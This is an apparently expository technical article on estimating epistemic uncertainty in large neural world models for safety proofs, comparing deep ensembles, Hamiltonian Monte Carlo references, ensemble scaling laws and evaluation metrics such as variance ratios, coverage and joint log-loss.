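# Scalable epistemic uncertainty for large neural world models

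## What a safety argument asks of a world model's uncertainty

A world model predicts future states or observations of an environment from past ones and the actions an agent takes. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning train these models on recorded experience so that a machine can test an action in the model before taking it in the world. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write the model as a probability distribution, p_θ(s′, o′, r | s, a), where θ denotes the network's weights. Given the current state s and an action a, it assigns probabilities to the next state s′, the next observation o′ and the reward r.

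Many proposals for safe AI require both a model's prediction and a measure of how wrong that prediction could be because of gaps in the model's knowledge. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty. The standard ways of estimating it involve training several networks or sampling many versions of one, which takes too much compute for very large networks. Scalable epistemic uncertainty is the problem of finding estimates that are practical to compute at that scale and still good enough to support a safety argument.

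### Kinds of world model and their uses

State-based models take in and predict a short list of physical quantities such as positions, angles and speeds. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an ensemble of learned models to train a remote-controlled race car that runs at 60 control steps a second. The input was 45 numbers covering the five most recent state measurements.

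Latent models compress camera images into a compact internal representation, the latent state, and predict how that state will change. The best-known family, Dreamer, is built around the recurrent state-space model, which combines a deterministic memory with a random component. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes this model as a dominant architecture for control from images.

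Video-generating models predict the images themselves. Google DeepMind's Genie, for example, learned from unlabelled video to generate environments in which a user can act. World models therefore predict anything from a few dozen numbers, for the race car, to every pixel of every frame, for Genie.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world-model safety, distinguishes three uses of a world model. A planner can query the model during operation to compare candidate actions. A policy, meaning a rule that maps situations to actions, can learn from trajectories that the model generates, and may then run without the model. Developers can also use the model to simulate and rank policies before deployment.

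In all three uses, prediction errors can affect decisions. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. If the robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model may predict a clear path and the planner may choose it, and a delay in execution may then leave too little time to stop. They also note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A model with a low average error can therefore still lead to bad plans, because the planner searches for good predicted outcomes rather than sampling situations at random, and may select actions whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

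### Ignorance and chance

A car is following a van along a winter road. The van may turn left or right at the next junction, and drivers in identical circumstances do both. This is aleatoric uncertainty, randomness in the environment that no amount of data removes. There is also black ice ahead, and the car's world model was trained only on summer drives. How far the car will slide is uncertain too, but this uncertainty is epistemic, because data from a few hundred icy drives would remove most of it. The line between the two kinds depends on what the model observes. If a sensor detected the van's indicator, the model could learn to predict some of the turns that would otherwise seem random.

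A common way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is a probabilistic ensemble, a set of separately trained networks that each output a mean and a noise level. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) explains that the noise levels capture the aleatoric part, while disagreement among the networks reflects the epistemic part, which vanishes in the limit of infinite data. Suppose three networks predict stopping distances of 11.9, 12.0 and 12.1 metres on dry asphalt, and 20, 35 and 50 metres on ice. The standard deviation across the networks is below 0.1 metres on asphalt and about 12 metres on ice, though each network's own noise term might be half a metre on both surfaces.

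Berger and colleagues note that agreement among the networks indicates a reliable model only if the networks have enough capacity to represent the environment. If every network is too simple in the same way, they can agree on a wrong answer, and more data will only make them agree more closely.

The Bayesian account gives these estimates a definition. Before training, a prior P(θ) assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. After the training data D, Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior:

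P(θ | D) ∝ P(D | θ) · P(θ)

Weight settings that explain the data well gain probability and the others lose it. A prediction then averages over all of them, in proportion to their posterior probability:

p(s′ | s, a, D) = ∫ p(s′ | s, a, θ) · P(θ | D) dθ

This average is the predictive distribution. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a large network, so in practice practitioners draw M weight settings and average their predictions. A deep ensemble averages predictions in the same way, but uses a handful of separately trained networks instead of the draws.

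Averaging the predictions of different weight settings discards how much they disagree, which matters for safety. If ten weight settings each give a crash a probability of 10 per cent, the predictive probability is 10 per cent. It is also 10 per cent if nine give a probability of zero and one gives 100 per cent. A cautious designer would treat the two cases differently, and needs the individual predictions, or at least their spread, to tell them apart.

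### The error bound behind many safety proofs

Proofs in safe reinforcement learning usually compress all of this into two functions, a mean prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), where x stands for a state together with an action. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, stated the central assumption in a form that is still in use. If f is the true dynamics, there is a number β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

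|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β · σ(x) for all x at once.

Their version also holds after every new batch of measurements. If the environment is noisy, the bound applies to f, the noise-free part of the next state, and the proof handles the noise separately.

This assumption is much stronger than ordinary calibration because it requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals contain the truth for all x at once. Calibrated 95 per cent intervals still miss the truth on one transition in twenty, and those misses may all be on the ice.

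A short calculation then gives the verdict. Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle, and the model predicts that an action will leave a gap of 3 metres, with σ = 0.3 and β = 2.

1. By the assumption, the true gap lies between 2.4 and 3.6 metres.
2. Every value in that interval respects the 2-metre rule.
3. The action is therefore safe, with probability at least 1 − δ.

With σ = 0.6 the interval runs from 1.8 to 4.2 metres, and the check refuses the action. The action may still be safe, since a refusal means only that the check could not prove it safe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) states the general argument that if every next state the uncertain model allows is safe, the true next state is safe too. This argument fails if the reported σ is too small.

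To handle tasks that last longer than one step, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a Lyapunov function, which works like height in a bowl. If every step takes the system lower, it never leaves the bowl and eventually settles at the bottom. They converted the interval for the next state into an interval for the next height, and checked on a fine grid of states that even the top of that interval was sufficiently below the current height. If the check succeeds at every grid point in the region, the whole region is stable with probability at least 1 − δ. They demonstrated this on a simulated pendulum, which a neural-network policy balanced upright without ever letting it fall.

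In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) also assume that the true dynamics belong to a set of plausible models, defined as all functions that stay within β · σ of the mean. The cautious approach would be to find the worst model in that set, but they call this maximisation intractable. They instead add a penalty proportional to σ to the predicted cost of each step, and switch to a conservative backup policy whenever the cost so far plus the penalised forecast reaches the budget. They prove that, if the assumption holds, the agent stays within its budget in every episode with probability 1 − δ.

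Whether the bound holds depends on the kind of model. For Gaussian processes, statistical models that yield a mean and a σ in closed form, the bound is a theorem. Vignola and colleagues give an explicit formula for β, provided the user knows in advance a number B that limits how irregular the true dynamics can be. Neural networks have no such theorem. According to *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026), the calibrated-model assumption is "very common in literature", and a neural network's one-step predictions can be recalibrated. Wendl and colleagues also refer to recalibration after training. But recalibration adjusts the intervals until they cover the right share of a held-out set of transitions. This gives the right coverage on average over that set, while the proofs need the bound to hold at every state, including unvisited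 ones.

The race car shows a wide gap between theorem and practice. Vignola and colleagues require a policy to be safe in each of M sampled models, and they prove how large M must be for one sample to lie close to the truth. M grows exponentially with the number of state components. With 45 components, a failure probability of 5 per cent, and the remaining terms of the exponent set to 1 for illustration, M is about 10²⁰. They acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples suffice in practice. Enforcing the constraint across a deep ensemble kept the car safe in three repeated runs, whereas a baseline that used only the ensemble's mean incurred higher collision costs. The theorem does not cover this result, which is encouraging but comes from one small system.

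### Guaranteed safe AI

Similar assumptions appear in proposals that reach well beyond robotics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees like those society expects of aircraft and nuclear plants. Such a guarantee has three components: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that, relative to the world model, either proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it fails to.

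A proof about a wrong model guarantees nothing, so Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the conservative side. The model must also represent uncertainty that comes with probabilities (Bayesian) and uncertainty for which nobody can supply them (Knightian). Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that the model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable.

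If a world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proven safe in the model stays safe in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this guarantee is about 37 per cent for ε = 0.001 and 99.9 per cent for ε = 0.000001. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on ε, which has to be established separately.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" notes that many machine-learning methods tend to be confidently wrong in novel situations. According to the paper, Bayesian inference over world models solves this in theory, but exact inference is typically intractable. The paper names two kinds of approximation. One trains a neural network to sample from the posterior (a generative flow network), and the other keeps a population of candidate models and reweights it as data arrive (sequential Monte Carlo). The argument for both is that they approach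 the true posterior as computation grows, but this does not establish how accurate they are with a practical amount of computation. The paper also rates world models from 0 to 5 by the safety each would provide, and places a trained black-box simulator at level 1.

### A Bayesian bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out one possible verifier in detail. The verifier estimates the probability that a proposed action causes harm and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. It considers several theories of the world, one of which is assumed to be correct. Averaging the theories' harm estimates fails when the correct theory is in the minority. Taking the highest estimate is always safe, but a single implausible theory could then block every action, so the method weights or selects theories by their posterior probability.

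They prove two main bounds. The first applies to independent draws from a fixed distribution. After enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the one given by a "cautious" theory, which maximises posterior probability times predicted harm. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough. The second bound drops the independence condition, which an agent that learns as it acts would violate. This bound is the highest harm estimate among all theories whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of the theories ranked at or above them. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

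Both results require the true theory to be in a countable set and to have a prior probability above zero. This is demanding for a neural world model, because some setting of the weights would have to reproduce the environment exactly, and a continuous prior over weights gives any single setting a probability of zero. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing from the set, the posterior can concentrate on the theories closest to it. In that case the uncertainty shrinks to zero while an error remains.

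Their experiment used a deliberately small game with ten possible actions and 1,024 candidate theories. An episode ends in an explosion if the reward is too high. With equal priors and δ = 0.05, the second bound requires an α below about 0.00005. At very low α, the guardrail rejected almost every action. At α close to 1, it usually underestimated the harm of the dangerous actions, and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail built on the plain posterior average.

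Bengio and colleagues leave open how to compute any of this at scale. Their list of open problems includes estimating the posterior efficiently, finding the cautious theory, and determining how approximation errors affect the bound. They suggest that a plausible way to estimate the posterior is to train a network to output the estimates directly. They add that finding the set of credible theories for the second bound is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

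### Errors of scale and errors of order

An uncertainty estimate can fail these arguments in two ways. Suppose the true prediction errors in three situations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. An estimate of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 is wrong in scale. It is too small by the same factor everywhere, so multiplying by β = 2 corrects it. An estimate of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 is wrong in order, because it is lowest where the error is highest. Covering the error in the third situation takes β = 4, which makes the interval in the first situation sixteen times as wide as the error there. A safety check using these intervals would reject harmless actions to guard against one dangerous case, and choosing β would require data from that case.

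Some safety methods mainly need a model's uncertainties to be in the right order, while others also need their scale to be right. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's predictions only where the epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble is below a threshold. If every uncertainty were halved, halving the threshold would select the same situations, so this method depends mainly on order. The safety filter in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) uses an ensemble to compute reachable sets, the regions in which the system could end up. It also needs the right scale because the uncertainties affect the physical size of those regions.

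Berger and colleagues found that the measured uncertainty of Dreamer-type latent models can fall as their prediction error grows. They trained the models on four simulated control tasks, used an ensemble of five next-state predictors to measure uncertainty, and ran 50-step rollouts, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. In state-based models, rollouts from unfamiliar starting points became unstable, and the ensemble's disagreement rose with the error. The latent rollouts tended to drift back towards regions that the training data covered well, where disagreement fell even as the predicted trajectory moved further from what the real system would have done.

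## Building an expensive reference and counting its cost

In the Dreamer experiments, the five predictors could agree more closely as their predictions drifted away from the real system. The small ensemble may have estimated the model's epistemic uncertainty poorly, or even the best possible estimate may have missed the error. To find out which, researchers need a reference estimate that takes too much compute to deploy but is good enough to judge less compute-intensive ones by. The usual choices are a deep ensemble and a long run of posterior sampling.

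### Training the same network several times

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles in 2017. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) summarises the method as training one architecture several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and averaging the predictions. The seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) rates deep ensembles as the gold standard among the methods it surveys. A network's training loss has many separate low regions, and separate runs tend to end in different ones, while a method that perturbs a single trained network stays in one.

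Chua and colleagues brought the idea to learned dynamics in 2018 with PETS, short for probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling. As in any probabilistic ensemble, each network m outputs a mean μ_m and a variance v_m for the next state. For one component of the state, training minimises

(s′ − μ_m)² / (2 v_m) + ½ log v_m.

The first term penalises prediction errors, but less so where the network predicts a lot of noise. The second term stops the network from predicting a lot of noise everywhere. The ensemble's total variance is the average of the v_m plus the variance of the μ_m. For the three stopping distances predicted on ice, this gives 0.25 + 150 square metres, almost all of it epistemic.

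PETS differs from a plain deep ensemble only in that it trains each member on its own bootstrap sample, a dataset of the same size drawn with replacement from the original. Each sample leaves out about 37 per cent of the transitions and repeats others. Disagreement between members therefore also reflects how much the predictions depend on which transitions were collected.

Jain and Bates ask how much this matters. They measure epistemic uncertainty as mutual information, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. In the earlier crash example, mutual information is zero when all ten weight settings predict a 10 per cent chance of a crash, and 0.33 nats when one is certain of a crash and the other nine rule it out. They prove that, as the dataset grows, networks fitted to randomly reweighted copies of it give the same mutual information as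 the Bayesian posterior. They then split this bootstrap estimate into a part due to the data and a part due to the seed, and a deep ensemble has only the seed part.

To compare the uncertainty due to the seed with that due to the data, they trained B networks on the full dataset and B more on each of B reweighted copies, which makes 30 networks for B = 5. The seed accounted for most of the uncertainty across several classification tasks. This gives a frequentist justification for deep ensembles that does not treat the members as draws from a posterior. But the proof assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true process and that no two settings compute the same function. Neural networks violate the second assumption, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights without changing any prediction.

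### Sampling the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples weight settings from a distribution that converges to the posterior as the run gets longer. It treats the weights θ as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape of height −f(θ), where f(θ) = log P(D | θ) + log P(θ). One round goes as follows.

1. Give the particle a random momentum m, with one component for each weight.
2. Follow its motion in small steps. Each step needs the gradient of f over the whole training set.
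3. Accept the end point θ′, where the momentum is m′, with probability min{1, exp[f(θ′) − f(θ) + ½|m|² − ½|m′|²]}. Otherwise stay at θ.
4. Record the weights and start again with a new momentum.

If the simulated motion were perfect, the exponent would be zero and the sampler would accept every end point. The acceptance step corrects for the error from simulating the motion in finite steps.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran this procedure on modern networks without trying to limit the computation. Their main image model was ResNet-20, a classifier with roughly 270,000 weights in its standard form, trained on 40,960 small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They set the length of each simulated path from the width of the prior. With a step size of 0.00001, each path took 70,248 steps, and each step required a full pass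 over the data. They ran three chains of 290 rounds each, which needed about 61 million passes, and kept 720 samples after discarding the first 50 rounds of each chain. One sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. An ordinary training run of the same network took 500 passes, so the reference required as much computation as about 120,000 ordinary runs.

No test can prove that a chain has explored the whole posterior, as Izmailov and colleagues concede. They compared the variation between chains with the variation within each chain. The two nearly matched for about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but differed greatly for some individual weights. The chains had reached similar predictions through different weights, and for a predictive model, agreement in predictions matters more than agreement in weights.

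They then measured how closely methods that need less compute reproduced the sampled posterior's predictions. Agreement is the share of test images on which two methods choose the same class. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between their class probabilities, averaged over images, so zero means identical predictions. The last row of the table compares one HMC chain with the other two to show how closely two HMC references match.

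| Method | Agreement, normal images | Total variation, normal images | Agreement, corrupted images | Total variation, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| Mean-field variational inference (an independent Gaussian for each weight) | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Best sampler using small batches of data | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
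| One HMC chain | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |

The deep ensemble came closer to HMC than variational inference did, although variational inference is more explicitly Bayesian. The ensemble's total variation distance from HMC was still about one and a half times the distance between HMC chains, and it had 50 members, ten times as many as a typical dynamics ensemble. Both measures compare average predictions, so they do not show whether the spread among the ensemble's members matched the spread among the HMC samples.

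On corrupted (blurred or noisy) test images, the HMC reference classified 70.9 per cent correctly, about the same as a single trained network, while the deep ensemble classified 77.0 per cent correctly. Izmailov and colleagues could improve HMC's robustness by artificially sharpening the posterior, which departs from Bayes' rule. A method that matches the sampled posterior more closely can therefore make less accurate predictions. This matters for a world model because it leaves its training distribution as soon as a planner tries unfamiliar actions.

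The exact reference also describes a slightly different network from the one a developer would train. Izmailov and colleagues turned off data augmentation, replaced batch normalisation because it makes the output for one training example depend on the others, and used a smoother activation function so that the sampler would accept more end points.

### The cost at a billion weights

A model with one billion weights, stored at 4 bytes each, takes up 4 gigabytes. A Gaussian posterior over those weights needs a covariance for every pair. Since the matrix is symmetric, n weights give n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries:

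10⁹ × (10⁹ + 1) / 2 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ entries, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ bytes.

For a network with a billion weights, the full covariance matrix of a Gaussian posterior takes up 2 exabytes, 500 million times the size of the model. It takes up 2 terabytes for a million weights and 20 gigabytes for a hundred thousand, so it is only practical for small networks. A Gaussian can also represent only one peak. In a two-dimensional slice through the ResNet-20 posterior, Izmailov and colleagues found samples from one HMC chain in three apparently separate peaks.

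Long sampling runs scale no better. Developers of very large models often make only one or a few passes over the training data. If a billion-weight model needed the same 61 million passes as ResNet-20, building its reference would take as much compute as tens of millions of training runs. Nobody knows how many passes a model that size would need, but the number would have to be millions of times smaller for the reference to be practical.

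A five-member ensemble needs five independent training runs, 20 gigabytes of storage and five evaluations for every prediction. A large developer could conceivably do this as a one-off experiment, but not routinely for each model release. The resulting uncertainty estimate is also imprecise. For roughly Gaussian predictions, the standard deviation estimated from M members has a relative error of about 1/√(2(M − 1)), which is 35 per cent for five members and 10 per cent for fifty. A method that needs less compute and whose spread differs from a five-member reference by 20 per cent on some input may therefore be no worse than the reference. Averaging over many test inputs reduces this error less than one might expect, because the same five networks produce all of the predictions.

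The same compute could instead train one larger model. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared ensembles with single models that had the same total number of parameters and the same training data. Most ensembles predicted worse than the larger single model, though the gap narrowed as models grew. A developer who cares mainly about accuracy therefore has little reason to build the reference.

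### A ladder of smaller models

The practical alternative is to build the reference for models small enough to make it feasible, then extrapolate to larger ones. For a billion-weight world model, a developer might reasonably use HMC as the reference at a hundred thousand weights, dozens of independent networks at one to ten million, and two or three at a hundred million. The developer runs the less compute-intensive method at every size, compares it with the reference there, and checks whether the gap widens as the model grows. If it does, a good result at a hundred million weights is weak evidence of how the method will perform at a billion.

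Ravanbakhsh and colleagues built such a ladder for text. They trained byte-level transformers with 0.86 million to 170 million parameters, increasing the number of layers in proportion to the width, and used three seeds for most sizes. They gave each data budget its own learning-rate decay, because a checkpoint from the middle of a longer run has not settled and its disagreement with other seeds is hard to interpret. They then fitted a power law, spread ≈ c · N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters.

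With so few sizes, the fitted exponent is sensitive to which runs are included. For Pythia, a public family of language models with five usable sizes from 14 to 405 million parameters, the fit gave γ = 0.138. Leaving out one size at a time moved γ between 0.118 and 0.158, and including some poorly trained runs that had been filtered out raised it to 0.169. Extrapolating these values to a model a hundred times larger predicts that between 46 and 58 per cent of the spread remains. A ladder should therefore have as many sizes as the budget allows, and the largest should be as close as possible to the model to be deployed.

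A small ensemble's variance also needs a correction before it can be compared with a larger one's. The variance of S members around their own mean is on average (S − 1)/S of the true variance, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues multiplied it by S/(S − 1), which doubles it for a pair. They also found that members that share part of their training disagree much less, so the reference has to consist of networks trained separately from the start.

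### Errors that every member shares

Even a perfect ensemble measures only the disagreement among its networks. In the earlier example, the three networks predicted that the car would slide 20, 35 and 50 metres on ice. If it actually slides 80 metres, their squared errors are 3,600, 2,025 and 900, with an average of 2,175. The ensemble's mean prediction is 35 metres, which has a squared error of 2,025. The difference of 150 is exactly the variance among the three predictions, so the ensemble measures only about 7 per cent of the average squared error as disagreement. The remaining 2,025 is error that all three networks share.

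Ravanbakhsh and colleagues apply the same identity to language models, with cross-entropy loss in place of squared error. The loss of any model is at least E, a floor set by the randomness of text, and everything above the floor is reducible. If a model's probabilities are calibrated, they show that this reducible loss equals the information about the next token that the context contains and the model fails to use, which is a reasonable definition of epistemic uncertainty. To check calibration, they adjusted the probabilities of 45 public models and found that the adjustment improved the loss by less than 0.34 per cent. For an ensemble they then write

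average member loss − E = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − E).

The first bracket is the spread, which they call the visible part. The second is the invisible part, which includes errors the members share, such as those caused by an architecture too small to represent the truth.

They measured both parts on web text from August 2026, recent enough to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. They used their own byte-level models, three public families with several seeds at each size (Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi), and pairs of similar-sized models from two generations of Alibaba's Qwen. The Qwen pairs differ in training data as well as seed, so they are a looser ensemble. The table gives the exponents describing how each part fell as models grew.

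| Family | Parameters per member | Visible exponent | Invisible exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level models | 0.86 million to 170 million | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 405 million | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 76 million to 1.3 billion | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 190 million to 1.3 billion | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Qwen pairs | 0.5 billion to 15 billion | 0.12 | 0.28 |
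| Delphi | 0.4 billion to 9.7 billion | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Pythia's visible exponent is higher here than the 0.138 above because this fit omits its two smallest sizes. In every family the invisible part fell faster with size than the visible part. With Delphi's exponents, a model ten times larger has 37 per cent less spread and 53 per cent less invisible loss, so disagreement makes up a growing share of the total. That share was still small for Delphi's largest models, which have 9.7 billion parameters. Their reducible loss was about 0.129 nats per byte and their corrected spread was 0.016, so independent training from scratch made only about an eighth of the epistemic uncertainty visible.

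These shares depend on the floor E, which nobody can measure directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it at 0.317 nats per byte by fitting all the public families together, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334. The upper end is the lowest loss any model in their tests achieved, since the floor cannot be higher. Across this range, the visible share for the largest Delphi models runs from about 9 to 14 per cent. If the floor were zero, the share would shrink with model size in all four public groups they tested. For the public families, the trend reverses at floors between about 0.14 and 0.20, below the plausible range. It is therefore reasonably certain that the visible share grows with model size, but less certain how large the share is. The spread exponents do not depend on E.

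The extrapolation to a trillion parameters is weaker still. Their fits predict a visible share between 13 and 33 per cent, depending on the family. A different formula, in which the total reducible loss follows a single power law, fitted the existing data about equally well but would eventually predict a share above 100 per cent, which is impossible.

Their data also conflict with the asymptotic theory behind ensembles. Jain and Bates prove that mutual information falls in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. In the byte-level models, spread changed little when the data grew from 25 to 400 bytes per parameter, though it should have fallen to about a sixteenth. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues attribute the slow decline with model size to difficult tokens, on which disagreement persists as models grow, while it disappears quickly on easy ones. These models give little support to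 the usual assumption in safety arguments that more data will shrink the reported uncertainty.

### Collapse in large models

Andreas Kirsch's 2025 paper on implicit ensembles described falling disagreement as a collapse of epistemic uncertainty. He argues that a large network behaves internally like an average of many smaller predictors. Averages vary less than their components, so two large networks trained from different seeds disagree less than two small ones do. He reproduced the effect by building ensembles of ensembles, and found a similar decline in wider networks, including image classifiers. He also showed that splitting a large network into diverse sub-models could recover some of the lost disagreement.

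A falling spread between ensemble members is a problem only if their error falls more slowly. From the smallest Delphi model (447 million parameters) to the largest (9.7 billion), the spread fell by 48 per cent and the estimated reducible loss by 63 per cent. The factor by which a user would have to multiply the spread to match the whole reducible loss therefore fell from about 11 to about 8. On this evidence the collapse is real, but the error shrinks faster. Kirsch's account would be more worrying in a domain where the members share a large error that does not shrink with size, such as an error about the effect of an obstacle absent from the training data.

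A constant multiplier also corrects only the scale of the spread, not how it ranks contexts by error. To test how well spread tracks error, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared each small model's predictions in each context with those of a stronger model that stood in for the truth, such as the 30-billion-parameter MPT for Pythia. In the largest public models they tested, spread explained between 27 and 54 per cent of the variation in error, while the entropy of a single model explained between 10 and 27 per cent. In the byte-level models, entropy tracked error better than spread at every size. Spread also rose on unfamiliar material such as chess games and chemical formulas, sometimes severalfold.

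All of these measurements come from language models and classifiers. A world model predicts physical states or images, often through a latent state, so its exponents could be quite different. When the environment is a simulator, though, the developer can restart it from the same state many times, record what happens, and measure the invisible part directly at every size on the ladder, without estimating a floor.

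## Measuring how much uncertainty a cheap method loses

Given a reference estimate, a tester can run a method that uses less compute on the same inputs and compare the two. The comparison needs several metrics, because the second method can get the size of the uncertainties wrong, rank them in the wrong order, or misestimate the correlations between predictions. Comparing variances is a reasonable first step, since this directly shows how much uncertainty the second method has lost.

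### The variance ratio

For each input x, the tester divides the two epistemic variances:

r(x) = σ²_cheap(x) / σ²_ref(x)

A ratio of 0.25 means that the method's σ is half the reference's, so an interval of β · σ is half as wide. The tester should report the ratio separately for each kind of situation. If it is 1.1 on 95 dry-road inputs and 0.1 on five icy ones, the average is 1.05, which is close to 1 even though the method has lost 90 per cent of the variance on ice.

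A small reference ensemble also distorts the average ratio of the approximate method's variance to the ensemble's. Even if the method reported exactly the right variance everywhere, its average ratio against a five-member ensemble with Gaussian predictions would be 2, because the ensemble's variance is sometimes far too small and dividing by it inflates the ratio. The median would be about 1.2. With fifty members, the average falls to 1.04. Testers with few members should therefore use medians and compare the reference with a second, independent ensemble to see how much of the variation is noise.

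The ratio cannot be used to detect errors that a method shares with the reference. A method that uses less compute and perfectly reproduces the spread of the three networks on ice would score 1, even though the car's true sliding distance was 3.7 standard deviations from their mean prediction.

### Rank correlation with the actual error

To bring in the truth, the tester ranks n inputs by reported uncertainty and again by actual error. Spearman's rank correlation is

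ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between input i's two ranks. In the earlier example with three situations, the estimate that was wrong only in scale has a ρ of 1, and the one that was wrong in order has a ρ of −1. Halving or doubling every uncertainty leaves ρ unchanged, so it says nothing about scale.

Even a perfect σ would not reach a ρ of 1 on real data, because an uncertain prediction can turn out right by luck. The ρ of a method that uses less compute is therefore most informative when compared with the reference's ρ on the same inputs. Randomness in the environment lowers both values. In a simulator, the tester can remove most of this effect by measuring the error against the average of repeated runs.

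A high ρ can also hide the failures that matter most. If a method ranks 990 of 1,000 inputs perfectly but gives its ten lowest uncertainties to the ten inputs with the largest errors, the rank correlation is still 0.94.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A more targeted test asks whether uncertainty rises on inputs unlike the training data. The usual score, as Gillis and Trappenberg describe, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Apart from ties, it equals

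AUROC = P(u(x_new) > u(x_old)),

the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher uncertainty u than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

AUROC also doesn't measure the scale of the uncertainty, and it depends on which unfamiliar inputs the tester collected. A model that flags snow may miss a flooded road. AUROC can be 0.95 even if one unfamiliar input in twenty has lower uncertainty than every familiar one. Finally, a method can score well without approximating a posterior, for instance by measuring the distance to the training data. That is fine for an alarm, but it means a high AUROC isn't evidence that the uncertainty is the right size for an interval.

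### Interval coverage

Coverage tests the size directly. It is the share of outcomes yᵢ that fall inside the predicted intervals:

C = (1/n) · #{i : |yᵢ − μ(xᵢ)| ≤ β · σ_total(xᵢ)}

Here σ²_total is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic variances, because a recorded outcome contains both kinds of error. With β = 1.96 and Gaussian errors, C should be about 95 per cent.

Aleatoric noise can hide a complete loss of epistemic uncertainty. On dry asphalt in the stopping-distance example, the noise is 0.5 metres and the networks' predictions differ by about 0.08 metres. If a method reported no epistemic uncertainty, its coverage there would fall only from 95.0 to 94.7 per cent. On ice, where the predictions differ by about 12 metres, it would fall to about 6 per cent. If one transition in a hundred were on ice, overall coverage would still be 93.8 per cent.

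Testers should compute coverage separately for each kind of situation and report the average interval width beside it, since a method can reach any coverage by making its intervals wide enough. Conformal calibration, which adjusts intervals on held-out data, normally guarantees coverage only on average over all inputs. A simulator allows a stricter test. Testers can average repeated runs to estimate the noise-free dynamics f, then check whether |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β · σ(x) using only the epistemic σ. The safety proofs assume this form of the bound.

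### Joint log-loss

All the measures so far take one input at a time. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that epistemic uncertainty shows up best in joint predictions, which assign one probability to several outcomes together. Their example is a drawing that a random person might label a rabbit or a duck. A network might give each label a probability of 0.5 because people really are split on the drawing, or because it has seen too little data to know which label everyone would give. The prediction for a single label is the same in both cases.

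The difference appears when the network predicts two labels for the same drawing. If people are evenly split, the first label doesn't help predict the second, and each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. If people agree but the network lacks the data to predict which label they use, the two labels are certain to match, so rabbit–rabbit and duck–duck each have a probability of 0.5. Log-loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual outcome, so lower is better.

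| Model | Marginal loss, each label | Joint loss if the labels match | Joint loss if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the labels as independent | 0.693 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Treats the labels as certain to match | 0.693 | 0.693 | infinite |

Independent labels match half the time, so one matching pair does not show which model is better. The average joint loss over many drawings distinguishes the two models, but the marginal loss never does.

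For an ensemble or a set of M posterior samples, the joint prediction over τ inputs is

P̂(y₁, …, y_τ) = (1/M) Σₘ Πₜ pₘ(yₜ | xₜ).

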